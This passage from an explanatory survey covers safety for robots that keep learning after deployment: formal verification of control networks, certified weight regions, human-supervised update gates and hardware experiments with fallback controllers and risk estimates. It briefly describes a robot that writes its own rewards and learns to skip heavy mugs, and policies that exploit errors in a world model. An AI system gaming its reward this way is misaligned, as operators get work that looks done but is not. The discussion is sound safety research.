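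The number of pieces can still become enormous. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of active and inactive units. A verifier can usually rule out huge groups of them at once, but Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues (2024), in *Developing safe and explainable autonomous agents*, point out that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A verifier may therefore prove the property, find an input that violates it, or run out of time, which is not evidence either way.

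### From one command to a whole movement

Limiting each command does not determine where the hand ends up, so a correct proof of the speed limit does not rule out a collision. In the example, v never falls below 0.2 m/s, so the hand reaches the shelf within five seconds and hits it at about 0.3 m/s. To find the collision, engineers need a closed-loop analysis, which alternates between the network and a model of the robot's motion.

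Suppose the policy issues a new command every 0.1 seconds, so that x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.1·v(k). If the hand starts between 0.9 and 1 m from the shelf, the network commands between 0.7 and 0.8 m/s. Subtracting the largest movement (0.08 m) from the smallest distance gives a lower bound of 0.82 m on the next position, and subtracting the smallest movement (0.07 m) from the largest distance gives an upper bound of 0.93 m. The analysis then passes this new range through the network and repeats the calculation.

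After four steps, the computed range is 14.6 cm wide, but the hand's true possible positions cover only 6.6 cm. The calculation overestimates the range because it does not account for the hand moving faster when it is further away. Over a long movement, the computed range may grow until it includes collisions that cannot happen, and the proof then fails even though the policy is safe.

Verifiers reduce this error by using shapes that preserve some of the relations between variables. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes, many-sided shapes that can represent distance and speed rising together. Kaulen and colleagues report its developers' example of a car that must keep a safe distance for a set time. Such a proof covers only that period, the chosen starting states and the assumed physics. It therefore depends on the error bounds from the previous section, and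 a worn joint can invalidate it even if the network has not changed.

### Current limits on size and sensing

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared verifiers on shared problems. The 2025 edition had 25 sets of problems, each with its own networks, properties and time limits. A selection from the list by Kaulen and colleagues shows the range:

| Problem | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
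| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | The controlled system is stable within a region |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | The turn advice obeys stated rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The image label survives slight pixel changes |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 | 4 | The steering stays close to a simpler model |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | The image label survives pixel changes |

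The competition included these problems as challenges, so the tools did not necessarily solve them all. The properties also differ greatly in strength. The quadrotor problem concerns how a machine behaves over time, but its network is tiny, and a second small network stands in for the physics. The properties of the large image classifier cover only images close to particular photographs, and some allow changes to a single pixel.

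A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One set of artificial networks in the competition had up to 67 million parameters, but they took only two inputs and had a special structure that permits fast checking. The vision transformers, which use the same kind of network as many language models, had only two or three layers because larger ones are hard to verify. They labelled about 60% of undisturbed images correctly. None of the 25 sets contained a vision-language-action model.

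For small networks, checking can be fast enough for nightly updates. The ACAS Xu problem consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, and some of the original checks took days or never finished. The 2025 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) allowed 116 seconds per check. A tool that finishes each check within that limit can check four properties of one network in under eight minutes. That is still far too slow for a robot arm that changes its weights every second. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the next edition still compared tools on scalability and speed.

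Verifiers can have bugs too. Under the 2025 scoring rules, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. One set of test problems contained only false properties, with violations that were deliberately hard to find, so a tool that claimed to have proved one of them probably had a bug. Some tools also offer results weaker than proofs. SobolBox, for example, samples the input range and may report with high confidence that a property holds, but its developer calls such a result unsound. A manufacturer that calls a network "verified" should therefore say which kind of result it obtained.

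Bianchi and colleagues give a robotic example in which verification made a practical difference. They trained policies to steer an endoscope through simulated colons and checked four properties, each of which forbade touching the wall in one direction. Of 300 trained models, only three provably satisfied all four. All three were trained with a penalty for touching the wall, but most policies trained with that penalty still failed.

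Verification could also help choose among candidate updates. If engineers test 300 policies and keep those without a failure, some may have passed by luck. A valid proof is equally reliable however many candidates they check. Proofs take much more computing time than tests, and Bianchi and colleagues say that verification is therefore usually left until the end of training. During training, they use a faster method that estimates from samples how often a policy violates a property.

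### Reusing a proof after an update

Suppose the arm learns overnight to move faster when it is far from the shelf, and the update raises the weight on the first ReLU from 1 to 1.3. At x = 1, the speed is now 1.04 m/s. The policy exceeds the limit whenever x is above 0.969, a region that covers about 3% of the range. The probability that fifty tests at uniformly random distances all miss this region is 0.969^50, or about 21%. Bringing that probability below 1% would take 148 tests.

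In this case, an engineer could guess to look at x = 1. With more inputs, the dangerous corner is much smaller and harder to guess. If a failure required each of five inputs to lie in the top 3.1% of its range, random testing would find it about once in 36 million attempts. A verifier searches by narrowing down where violations could be, so it does not miss a small corner just because random inputs rarely fall there.

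Much of the old proof can be reused after the update. The split at x = 0.6 is still useful, and for distances below it the new bound is 1.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.82, which is within the limit. Only the other piece fails. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) applies this idea to larger networks. Its method takes the tree of splits from the old network, removes or reorders those that contributed little, and starts verifying the updated network from the resulting tree. The two networks must have the same architecture. The verifier computes new bounds for each piece, so a poor choice of splits slows verification but does not produce a false proof.

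Another method writes the network as a set of equations and uses a solver to search for values that satisfy them but break the limit. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the network stays within the limit. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) introduces DeepInc, a solver that checks whether the key steps of the old proof still hold with the new weights. When the weights had changed little, this was usually faster in its experiments than starting again.

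Engineers may also need a new proof when the network stays the same but the task changes. If someone moves the shelf to 1.3 m from the hand's starting point, the original network commands 1.1 m/s, which breaks the limit. The old proof did not rule this out because it covered distances only up to 1 m. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) addresses changes to the properties and input ranges being checked for a fixed network. Its verifier stores combinations of ReLU states that it has already ruled out, and reuses them where it can show the reasoning still applies.

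None of these methods guarantees a large saving. An update that makes large changes to many weights may leave little of the old proof to reuse. Incremental verification also starts only once the new weights exist, so the robot must wait for the result before using them.

### Weights that are safe to learn

Engineers can avoid the wait by proving in advance which weights are acceptable. Let a and b be the two output weights of the small network, so that v = a·ReLU(x − 0.2) + b·ReLU(0.6 − x). The graph of v consists of straight segments, so its highest point must be at x = 0, 0.2, 0.6 or 1. The speeds there are 0.6b, 0.4b, 0.4a and 0.8a, so the limit holds for every distance if a ≤ 1.25 and b ≤ 5/3. If an update would set a to 1.3, which is outside this region, the software can use 1.25 instead without another proof.

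*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for networks with many weights. The method computes a permitted interval around the current value of each weight. Any learning algorithm can then update the weights, using any data, and the software moves each weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest permitted value. If the network must preserve several earlier tasks, each weight has to stay within its intervals for all of them.

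An optimizer finds the box by enlarging it while bound propagation estimates the worst performance that any weights inside it could produce. A penalty grows whenever this estimate violates the requirement. Because the optimizer can still make the box too large, a separate calculation checks the final box. InterContiNet, an earlier method for certified continual learning, instead started with a large, possibly unsafe box and shrank it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that its boxes tended to collapse, which left the network little room to learn.

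The certified box is usually smaller than the true safe region. For the small network, simple bounds with a split at x = 0.6 certify b only up to 0.83 when a may be as high as 1.25, although the true limit for b is 5/3. The bounds loosen as networks get deeper. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that this can effectively freeze the early layers, so that only the last ones can learn.

Their guarantee also differs from a speed limit for every input, because it concerns average performance over a distribution of examples. For a measure between 0 and 1, such as an error rate, they certify a true average of at most δ with confidence 1 − β if the worst measured average inside the box is at most

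δ − √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

where N is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, a certified error rate of 10% requires a measured worst case of about 6.1%. The examples must be independent draws from the same distribution. Successive camera frames from one robot are usually very similar, so 1,000 frames could contain much less information than the formula assumes.

The experiments used images and text. In one, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits one pair at a time, and the method certified a minimum accuracy on earlier pairs. In larger tests, the researchers updated only the last layer of an image classifier, or a single layer that processed the output of a frozen language model. The guarantees were useful there, but they do not show that the method would work for a whole robot policy.

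The box can also prevent the network from learning much. In a two-task digit experiment, accuracy on the new task averaged 20% with the basic method. When the researchers used examples from the new task to decide which weights to leave free, the average rose to 73%. A manufacturer preparing to fit longer fingers to the mug-lifting arm could collect such examples beforehand, but this isn't possible when a robot has to adapt to an unexpected fault.

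Robots add two difficulties. A robot's policy affects which situations it meets, so an updated arm may spend more of its time in situations that were rare among the old examples. Also, some old behaviour, such as how low the arm reached with its short fingers, is not worth preserving once the body has changed.

### Proofs that allow for several versions of the physics

Longer fingers require engineers to change the model of the robot's motion as well as the network. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes ways to change a verified model and its safety proof together, so that the new model also has a valid proof. A robot can keep several candidate models, act only in ways that are safe under all of them, and discard any model that its measurements contradict. For example, if engineers know only that the new fingers are 2 to 4 cm longer, the arm would keep its hand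 high enough for 4 cm until it had measured them.

The same principle can govern updates to the policy. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) discusses methods that accept an update only if they can certify an improvement under every model consistent with the data. Existing methods need a great deal of data and do not scale to general sets of states. The paper argues that training a policy first and verifying it afterwards is too brittle for machines that keep adapting, and proposes doing both together.

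Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contain no forklifts. A verifier that relied only on the model would approve the shortcut. In the proposed design, the verifier would also estimate how reliable the model is in each area, and would treat the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had more data. The paper sets out a research programme and does not test a complete system.

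### Gates for an update

Nobody can yet prove everything that matters about large robots, so Nguyen and colleagues propose a series of gates that each update must pass. The first gate limits the size of the update, which is the check that needs the least computation. A small change should be easier to detect and reverse if it proves harmful, and the gate rejects large changes before they take up simulator time.

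Small changes can still add up. If each nightly update may raise the arm's first weight by at most 0.2, the weight can go from 1 to 1.2 on the first night and to 1.4 on the second, giving top speeds of 0.96 m/s and then 1.12 m/s. Engineers could prevent this by measuring each change from the last verified version instead of from the previous night's. The survey's humanoid examples for this gate are only partly relevant, since they mostly restrict movements or exploration and do not limit changes to a policy already in use.

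The update is then tested in a physics simulator or in a world model, a learned network that predicts the results of actions. Both can be wrong about the hardware. Nguyen and colleagues are especially concerned about an outdated model of the robot's body, because it can make several safety checks wrong at once. For example, a movement that makes the real robot hit the crate would pass in a simulator that still contains the short fingers.

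Updates must then not degrade any of a protected list of safety-critical skills, a rule that Nguyen and colleagues call monotonicity. They consider this protection against forgetting necessary but largely an open problem, and they knew of no humanoid system that explicitly enforced it.

One difficulty is that someone must identify the skills to protect and test each one, including reactions the robot almost never uses. Certified weight regions could help with this gate because they prevent the loss of skills in advance, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have shown this only for classifiers. To track the problem over a robot's lifetime, Nguyen and colleagues suggest reporting a safety-regression rate, the share of update steps at which the robot is outside its permitted region.

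A further check before release compares the robot's goals with what its operator wants. This matters most when the robot writes its own rewards or practice tasks, because a person may never have examined them. An arm that rewards itself for mugs shelved per hour might learn to leave the heavy ones in the crate. The survey compares the check to training a model on human feedback, but gives no criterion for passing an update.

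Throughout the process, people can pause learning, restore an earlier version and lock parts of the system, such as a validated walking controller. This human oversight is the only one of the five safeguards that still applies after a release. Nguyen and colleagues suggest automating some of it with rules compiled from safety standards, and cite ShieldAgent, a program that checks the actions of software agents against written policies. ShieldAgent detected 90.1% of violations in its tests, so a similar program could assist a robot's human supervisors but would be a poor replacement for them.

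### Two designs for controlled adaptation

RoboSAPIENS, a project of European universities, institutes and companies, builds a similar check into the software that adapts the robot. In *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations*, Larsen, Ali and colleagues (2024) start from an established loop that monitors the robot, analyses any anomaly, plans a response and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. They add a step called Legitimate between planning and execution to check whether the changed robot can still do its work safely. This step uses formal methods, experiments on a digital twin (a simulation of that particular robot) and, where necessary, trials on the robot itself.

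One of the project's cases is a robot that takes apart old laptops. If a screw will not move, the robot might plan to change tools or apply more force. The Legitimate step would test that plan in simulation before the robot carried it out. If the step rejects every proposed change, people can update the adaptation software by hand.

A second component, the trustworthiness checker, sits between the adaptation software and the robot. It checks commands even if the Legitimate step has approved them, because that approval may rest on false assumptions about the robot's situation. It also checks experiments that the software requests to learn more. In the project's ship example, the vessel has to follow a zigzag course to gather data about how it moves, and the checker should permit this only if there is enough clear water around it.

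The 2024 article by Larsen and colleagues describes plans, to be demonstrated first on a small wheeled robot. They intended to verify the robot's route planner in many situations before operation, but said that this would not necessarily cover the adaptations. Those would depend on simulation, model checking (an automated search through a simplified model's possible states) and the checker. The plan therefore relies on the components with the least evidence behind them for the hardest part, which is approving a change that nobody foresaw.

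A US Navy research group tested parts of a comparable design. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, developed it for cameras that track activity on the decks of ships. Each network has a reserved set of weights and an active set that keeps learning. The active set can replace the reserved one only under these conditions:

- A human supervisor approves, unless someone has switched off this requirement.
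- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The old weights fail the standards, or they perform worse and the operators have chosen to maximize performance.

Monitors also check for unfamiliar images and use a stored test set to detect forgetting. New images are unlabelled, so monitors cannot measure accuracy on them and rely on indirect signs of confidence instead. The researchers found that these signs correlated with accuracy, so they are useful as a warning but not as proof.

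The experiments used rotated handwritten digits. A network trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees correctly classified every digit rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining extended the usable range when the rotation changed slowly, but made no significant difference when it changed quickly. Goodman and colleagues also proposed a certifier that would generate likely future images and predict when the system might fail, but left its evaluation to later work.

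### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that the network has the stated property, which may be the wrong one. The speed limit for the small network did not stop the hand from hitting the shelf. Engineers could add a rule that v must be at most 0.1 m/s when x is below 0.1 m, and a verifier would then reject the network. But, as with a safety filter, someone has to think of the rule first. Bianchi and colleagues note that people usually write such properties by hand, using knowledge of the task. They describe a method that collects and refines properties during training. An update can add to the problem by giving the robot a skill for which nobody has written rules.

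The range of possible distances can be written as [0, 1], but no formula describes every camera image that could show a mug on a shelf. Engineers therefore often verify behaviour under small changes to a given image. In the competition's vision-transformer problems, each colour value could change by at most 1/255 of its full range. A shadow, a wet lens or a mug seen from the other side changes an image far more than that.

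Another approach puts an image generator in front of the controller. In the taxiing problem from the competition, the generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers representing variations in the surroundings, and produces a picture of the taxiway. The controller computes its steering from that picture. The verifier treats the generator and controller as one network with four inputs, so the property it checks can refer to the aircraft's position instead of pixels.

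The resulting proof covers every picture that the generator can produce from those inputs, but no others. For example, it does not cover a real picture of a snowy taxiway if the training images had no snow. The generator also has to match the camera. If a technician fits a new camera to the mug-lifting arm, a proof based on the old images no longer applies, even if the policy's weights have not changed.

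## Experiments with robots that learn on hardware

A hardware experiment needs no model of the camera, the floor or the gripper, because the robot uses the real ones. However, its results describe only the robots tested, on the days they were tested. Researchers usually report how long a robot learned and how often it succeeded afterwards. They report much less regularly what went wrong during learning and what kept the damage small, which we also need to know to judge safety.

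### Learning under supervision

Researchers have used reinforcement learning on physical robots since the 1990s, at first for simple tasks. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues used it to train a four-legged robot that started on its back. In about an hour, the robot learned to roll over, stand up and walk without anyone resetting it. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine reported in *A Walk in the Park* (2022) that a four-legged robot learned to walk in 20 minutes. Favorable conditions can help robots learn this quickly. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues point out in *SLowRL* (2026) that another 20-minute result depended on a robot that stays upright without active balancing and on a restricted range of actions.

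Robot arms can jam or break what they hold. HIL-SERL, a system that Luo, Xu and colleagues published in 2025, therefore relies on an operator who watches the arm. When the arm gets stuck or approaches an unsafe state, the operator takes over by remote control, and the software adds the corrected movements to the training data.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) timed HIL-SERL's training on six tasks in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. After 6 minutes of training, it inserted a USB connector in 50 out of 50 attempts. It needed 8 minutes for another plug, and between 45 and 70 minutes for opening a drawer and hanging objects on a hook. The operator has to pay attention throughout, and Liu and colleagues list fatigue, uneven reaction times and labour costs as obstacles to longer training.

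AutoSERL replaces the operator with rules based on one recorded demonstration. If the robot's hand strays more than 2 cm from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, the software steers it back. If the hand makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the target, the software moves it to a recovery point and replays part of the demonstration. The software stops intervening once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions.

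AutoSERL reached 50 successes out of 50 on all six tasks in a total of 154 minutes, compared with 237 for HIL-SERL. Given the same time as AutoSERL, SERL, the underlying method without interventions, succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts at the USB task, 6 of 50 at hanging a correction tape and none at the other four tasks.

The interventions could also impair learning. When the researchers kept the steering but removed the recovery rule, the robot learned less well than with no interventions, because the steering could lead it into positions close to failure. When they never switched the interventions off, the drawer-opening policy improved for a while and then deteriorated, partly because it had come to rely on corrections. The researchers counted successes and interventions but not collisions or excessive forces, so their results do not show whether the rules protect equipment as well as an attentive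 operator does.

Companies now use human corrections to improve vision-language-action models too. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP, a method that trains the model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections that operators make by remote control while the robot works. A second network estimates whether each action brought the robot closer to finishing, and the model learns to favour the actions that did. The company reported that RECAP more than doubled the rate of work on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The tasks included making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. RECAP retrains the model between rounds of data collection, so people can test each new version before a robot runs it.

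A machine can also take over the physical part of supervision. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), Hu, Shi and colleagues used a robot arm to teach a small humanoid. The arm supported the humanoid, detected failures and put it back in its starting position. People therefore need to catch and lift the humanoid less often, but Liu and colleagues object that such arrangements need special hardware and coordination between robots.

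### Forgetting in the first minutes

Even a well-supervised robot can lose a skill it started with. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in more than 100 training runs on three robots. A Franka arm had to find, grasp and lift a cube using camera images, a Unitree Go1 quadruped had to follow joystick commands, and a model race car had to park at a given spot. Each began with a policy trained in simulation, which worked there but did worse on the real machine. For example, the arm often failed to grip the cube, and the car overshot its parking place.

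Continuing to train the policies on hardware could make them even worse. The critic, the network that estimates future reward, may overrate some actions after training in simulation, such as braking late on tyres that grip less than the simulated ones. The policy then shifts towards those actions and takes the car into situations where the critic's estimates are even less reliable. The new data change what the critic should predict, but the policy changes again before the critic has adjusted. In a simulated version of the race car, As and colleagues observed the critic's overestimates spread as driving deteriorated.

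Their analysis suggests letting the critic catch up before each change to the policy. Close to the critic's correct values, the resulting error in a policy update is at most

β · C · q^M · e

where e is the critic's initial error and q, a number below 1, is the fraction of it that remains after one critic update. M is the number of critic updates before each policy update, β is the policy's learning rate and C measures how strongly the critic's errors affect the policy. If q is 0.9, then 90% of the error remains when M = 1, but only 12% when M = 20.

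On all three robots, policies failed to improve when the software updated them after every critic update at the critic's learning rate. Updating the policy once per 20 critic updates, with a lower learning rate, made learning stable. It also helped to include old data from simulation, which the researchers mixed equally with new data at first and gradually phased out. Where simulation data are unavailable, they suggest running the initial policy for a few episodes before changing anything. Skipping this step noticeably reduced performance on the quadruped and the race car, but not on the arm.

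With the complete recipe, the arm grasped the cube almost every time after about ten minutes, including resets and data transfer. People still had to reset the robots and look after safety.

In another test, they trained two initial policies for the quadruped, one in 8,192 simulated environments with varied physics and one in 128. The two performed similarly in simulation, but the second was less stable on the real robot and earned much less reward. This matters for the plan to check updates in a simulator before release, because a check based on reward would have passed both policies.

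### A car that decides when to learn

In those experiments, people decided when learning began. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, automated that decision for a 1:10 scale model car. The car's world model predicts measurements and rewards 15 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead. The car starts retraining if the average error of either prediction rises more than three standard deviations above its recent mean, and stops when its reward and several internal measures have settled.

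The car first learned to drive in simulation. On the real track, it moved jerkily, came too close to the walls and eventually crashed. Once it began to retrain, its driving became stable in about eight minutes, and after a little over half an hour it earned roughly as much reward as in simulation. Domberg and Schildbach then put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car spun out in some corners and its reward fell by about 20%, until it learned to drive slightly slower.

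The socks revealed a weakness in the trigger. They sharply increased the prediction error for the car's rate of turning but barely changed the average error over all measurements. If the error for one of 20 equally noisy measurements grows tenfold, the average rises by only 45%. A robot could therefore miss a change that affects a single measurement, even if safety depends on that measurement.

Domberg and Schildbach discard experience from before each change. They argue that a car that kept training on data from its old tyres might take longer to stop cornering too fast. As and colleagues also phase out old data, but only after using them to stabilise the first updates. Discarding everything at once avoids training on outdated data but gives up skills that may still be useful. Domberg and Schildbach did not report testing whether the car still drove well after the socks covering its tyres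 were removed.

They consider safety unsolved, because a reinforcement learner has to repeat a mistake several times before learning to avoid it. A small car can survive hitting a track wall, but a delivery vehicle using the same method would need protection from outside the learned policy.

### Fallback controllers in a forest

The Runtime Learning Machine, published in 2025, protects robots that learn while they operate. It combines a learned policy with a fallback controller that does not learn, much as the Simplex arrangement does, but it relies on a wireless link to remote computers. Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026), in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, removed that link with CogRun, a system that runs entirely on a small computer carried by a quadruped. The learned policy acts 20 times a second, and the fallback controller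 computes its own commands in parallel 200 times a second.

The fallback controller takes over only once the robot comes within 1.2 m of an obstacle or its body height falls below 15 cm or rises above 45 cm. The paper calls the states inside these limits the safety set, but nobody has shown that the robot can always stay inside them, as control theory requires of a safe set. The 1.2 m limit may leave the fallback controller enough room to stop the robot. The height limit gives less warning, since a robot whose body has dropped to 15 cm may already be falling.

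CogRun also uses the fallback controller as a teacher. It stores the fallback's actions in a separate memory, and every training batch includes some of them. When choosing an action, it combines the policy's output with an average of remembered fallback actions from similar situations:

a = (1 − η) · a_policy + η · a_memory

The weight η rises from 0 to 1 as the robot approaches its limits. If the policy commands 0.8 m/s, the remembered actions average 0.2 m/s and η is 0.5, the robot walks at 0.5 m/s. The robot therefore moves more cautiously before the switch acts.

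Cai and colleagues compared CogRun with three other systems on a forest path of stones and packed dirt. Each system made 20 trips while learning to turn camera images and body measurements into motion commands. CogRun completed 19 trips without a fall or collision. On the other trip, it entered a dead zone, a place the robot can reach but not cross safely. The Runtime Learning Machine fell 6 times and collided 3 times, which leaves 11 completed trips (the paper lists 118 out of 20, which is impossible). The other two systems completed 10 trips each, with 6 or 7 falls.

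The other three systems also had a component meant to keep the robot safe when its learned policy failed, yet each system failed on about half its trips. The proofs for fallback controllers assume that the controller can still succeed when it takes over, which can easily be false on loose stones.

It is less clear why CogRun did so much better. The researchers tested its parts separately only on a simulated vehicle, where they measured reward, not falls. Both the choice of training examples and the mixing of actions improved reward in those tests, but the tests do not show which kept the real quadruped upright. CogRun's developers also helped develop two of the three competing systems, so a trial by an independent group would be valuable.

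### Small adapters and a recovery policy

SLowRL, the method of Daneshmand and colleagues, limits which changes learning can make to the policy. It freezes the weights from simulation, W₀, and trains a small addition to each layer:

W = W₀ + BA

In the smallest version, B is a single column of numbers and A is a single row. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, learning then adjusts 512 numbers instead of 65,536. Language-model developers already used this technique, called low-rank adaptation. It also makes rollback simple, because removing the adapter restores the original network exactly.

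A safety filter monitors the robot's tilt and other limits. When it predicts a violation, a recovery policy takes over and returns the robot to a stable standing position. The researchers trained the recovery policy in simulation with varied masses, friction and pushes, and used the same policy for every task.

They deliberately chose a fragile initial policy and counted falls, collisions and violations of joint limits during training. Their table gives these averages over four runs:

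| Training method | Failures while trotting | Failures while jumping |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no filter | 14.25 | 69 |
| All weights, with filter and recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Adapters, with filter and recovery policy | 0 | 2 |

The filter and recovery policy prevented about half of the trotting failures and three quarters of the jumping failures, and the adapters prevented most of the rest. These figures may be unreliable. The paper's text reports zero failures in every run, but its table lists two jumping failures. The text also gives 27 instead of 17.5 for jumping with all weights and the filter. The paper does not state whether the counts come from the real robot or a simulator.

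Another headline result, a 46.5% saving in training time, is the mean of two simulated results, 38% for trotting and 55% for jumping. The hardware evidence is narrower, covering a Unitree Go2 quadruped jumping on flat ground while a motion-capture system supplied its position and speed. Training with adapters for 60 minutes raised the average reward from −19 to −7. The reward levelled off near −15 when all weights were trained with the same safety measures.

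Daneshmand and colleagues describe the adapters as an intrinsic safety filter because the adapters discouraged abrupt changes of command. However, an adapter does not check actions. It restricts the directions in which the weights can move but not how far, so large values in B and A can still change the robot's behaviour completely. Limiting the size of these values would address this, but engineers would still need the separate filter.

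People also had to choose the filter's limits. The researchers found that limits learned in simulation often did not match the real robot, because the simulated critic's estimates were wrong for real contacts. They hope to learn these limits on hardware, which would require other protection while the filter is learning.

### Intervening when a risk estimate is unreliable

Some hazards are hard to express as a tilt or a distance. An arm that inserts a USB connector must press hard enough to push it in, but not so hard that it damages the socket. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trained a network to recognise such hazards from camera images, force measurements and the proposed action. The network learned from recorded failures in which people had marked the first unsafe moment.

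The network estimates future risk with the rule

Q(now) = c + (1 − c) · 0.99 · Q(next)

where c is 1 if a violation is happening and 0 otherwise. A violation that is certain to happen ten steps later therefore gives a risk of 0.90, and one that is 100 steps away gives 0.37. If the estimate reaches 0.65, a recovery policy takes over. With perfect predictions and ten steps per second, it would react to a certain violation about four seconds in advance. It would also let through an action with a 60% chance of an immediate violation. The researchers chose the threshold because it separated safe from unsafe actions well in recorded trials, not because they considered a 60% risk acceptable.

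The network may be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations, so it also estimates how well its training data support each prediction. Besides the value behind the risk estimate, it outputs three numbers, ν, α and β, and calculates

uncertainty = β / (ν(α − 1))

where ν represents the strength of the evidence. Suppose the estimated risk is only 0.20, with α = 2 and β = 0.4. If ν is 4, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the arm carries out the action. If ν is 0.5, the uncertainty rises to 0.8. This exceeds the limit of 0.45, so the recovery policy takes over even though the predicted risk is low.

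Shithil and Liu tested the idea on a Franka arm that had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a motherboard. They trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions and tested each final policy 50 times.

| Method | Final success rate | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, no intervention | 71% | 56 |
| Standard reinforcement learning (SAC), no intervention | 61% | 49 |
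| SAC with a penalty for violations | 70% | 37 |
| Recovery based on risk, earlier type of network | 68% | 35 |
| Recovery based on risk, SEVI's network | 66% | 32 |
| Recovery based on risk and uncertainty (SEVI) | 83% | 15 |

The two rows for SEVI's network use the same recovery policy and differ only in what triggers it. Adding uncertainty to the trigger cut unsafe events by more than half and raised the success rate. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two complete systems because it isolates the trigger's effect. An unsafe event still occurred about every 12 minutes with SEVI, and Shithil and Liu do not claim to guarantee safety.

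The network was also less reliable when the surroundings changed. In a separate test with familiar cables and objects, it detected 82% of the unsafe attempts. When the researchers rearranged the cables and added distracting objects, it detected only 57%. The uncertainty estimate still helped, since the earlier type of network detected 51%.

### What prevented harm, and who prepared it

None of these experiments removed people from safety work. They mostly moved the work from the training session to the preparations.

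| Experiment | Protection during learning | Work done beforehand | Harm reported during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, arms | Steering and recovery rules | One demonstration and two recovery points | Not counted |
| Domberg and Schildbach, model car | Small vehicle on a laboratory track | Training in simulation | Crashes, no total |
| Cai and colleagues, quadruped | Fallback controller | Route planner, physical model and limits | No falls or collisions in 20 trips |
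| Daneshmand and colleagues, quadruped | Filter and recovery policy | Tilt limits and recovery training in simulation | 0 to 2 failures per run, setting unclear |
| Shithil and Liu, arm | Learned risk estimate and recovery policy | 200 recovery demonstrations and labelled failures | 15 unsafe events per three hours |

An operator can recognise a hazard that nobody listed in advance, but may react too late or lose concentration. A fallback controller reacts quickly every time, but only to the limits that engineers gave it. A learned risk estimate can cover hazards that are hard to write down, but it has to be trained on examples of failure. Shithil and Liu trained their network on failures and used another 50 failed attempts to set their thresholds. The 15 unsafe events per session exclude these failures because the count began with online training.

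Laboratories also provide protection that researchers seldom count as part of the method. Vignola and colleagues, for example, used tyres as obstacles for their race car. Outside the laboratory, something else would have to provide this protection.

Engineers can avoid most of the danger by keeping the trial and error off the robot. In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a world model and then trained policies on its predictions. The policies ran on a four-legged ANYmal D and a Unitree G1 humanoid without further learning on the hardware. Falls in the predicted world damage nothing, but the policy can learn to exploit errors in the predictions, for instance by relying on a foothold that would slip in reality. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by training the world model on its own successive predictions, so that errors accumulate more slowly. The method cannot respond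 to a newly worn joint until the network receives data from the worn robot.

### Comparing unsafe events

Nobody can rank these protections from the published figures, because the researchers measured different things. Cai and colleagues count falls and collisions per trip. Shithil and Liu count breaches of forbidden areas and excessive forces per session, and treat one continuous failure as one event. Daneshmand and colleagues combine falls, collisions and joint-limit violations. Vignola and colleagues measure the energy lost in collisions. Fifteen events in three hours is five per hour, but readers cannot convert a result of no falls in 20 trips to an hourly rate without knowing how long the trips took.

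These experiments are also small. A robot that falls on one trip in ten still has a 12% chance of completing 20 trips without a fall, and the next section explains how many trials a stronger claim needs. Most repeated runs in these studies use a single robot of each type, so they provide little evidence about differences between supposedly identical machines. The longest hardware sessions described here lasted three hours, but joints wear over months. A robot that adapts well to its first change might still lose an important skill after its tenth.

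Finally, a count gives every event the same weight. In the USB experiment, a light touch in a forbidden area of the motherboard counts as much as a blow that breaks the socket. For a robot that works near people, an average of 15 events per session would mean very little without a record of what the robot hit, how hard, and whether anyone was within reach.

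## Testing a robot whose behaviour keeps changing

A few dozen successful episodes can show that a robot usually works, but they can't rule out a rare, dangerous fault, because a robot with such a fault will probably pass the same test. Learning makes the problem worse, because testers gather evidence about one version of the policy and the next update replaces that version.

### How much a clean record can show

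Suppose the mug-lifting arm has a frozen policy and fails with probability p in each episode, whatever happened in the others. The probability of n clean episodes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper limit on p, testers find the failure rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

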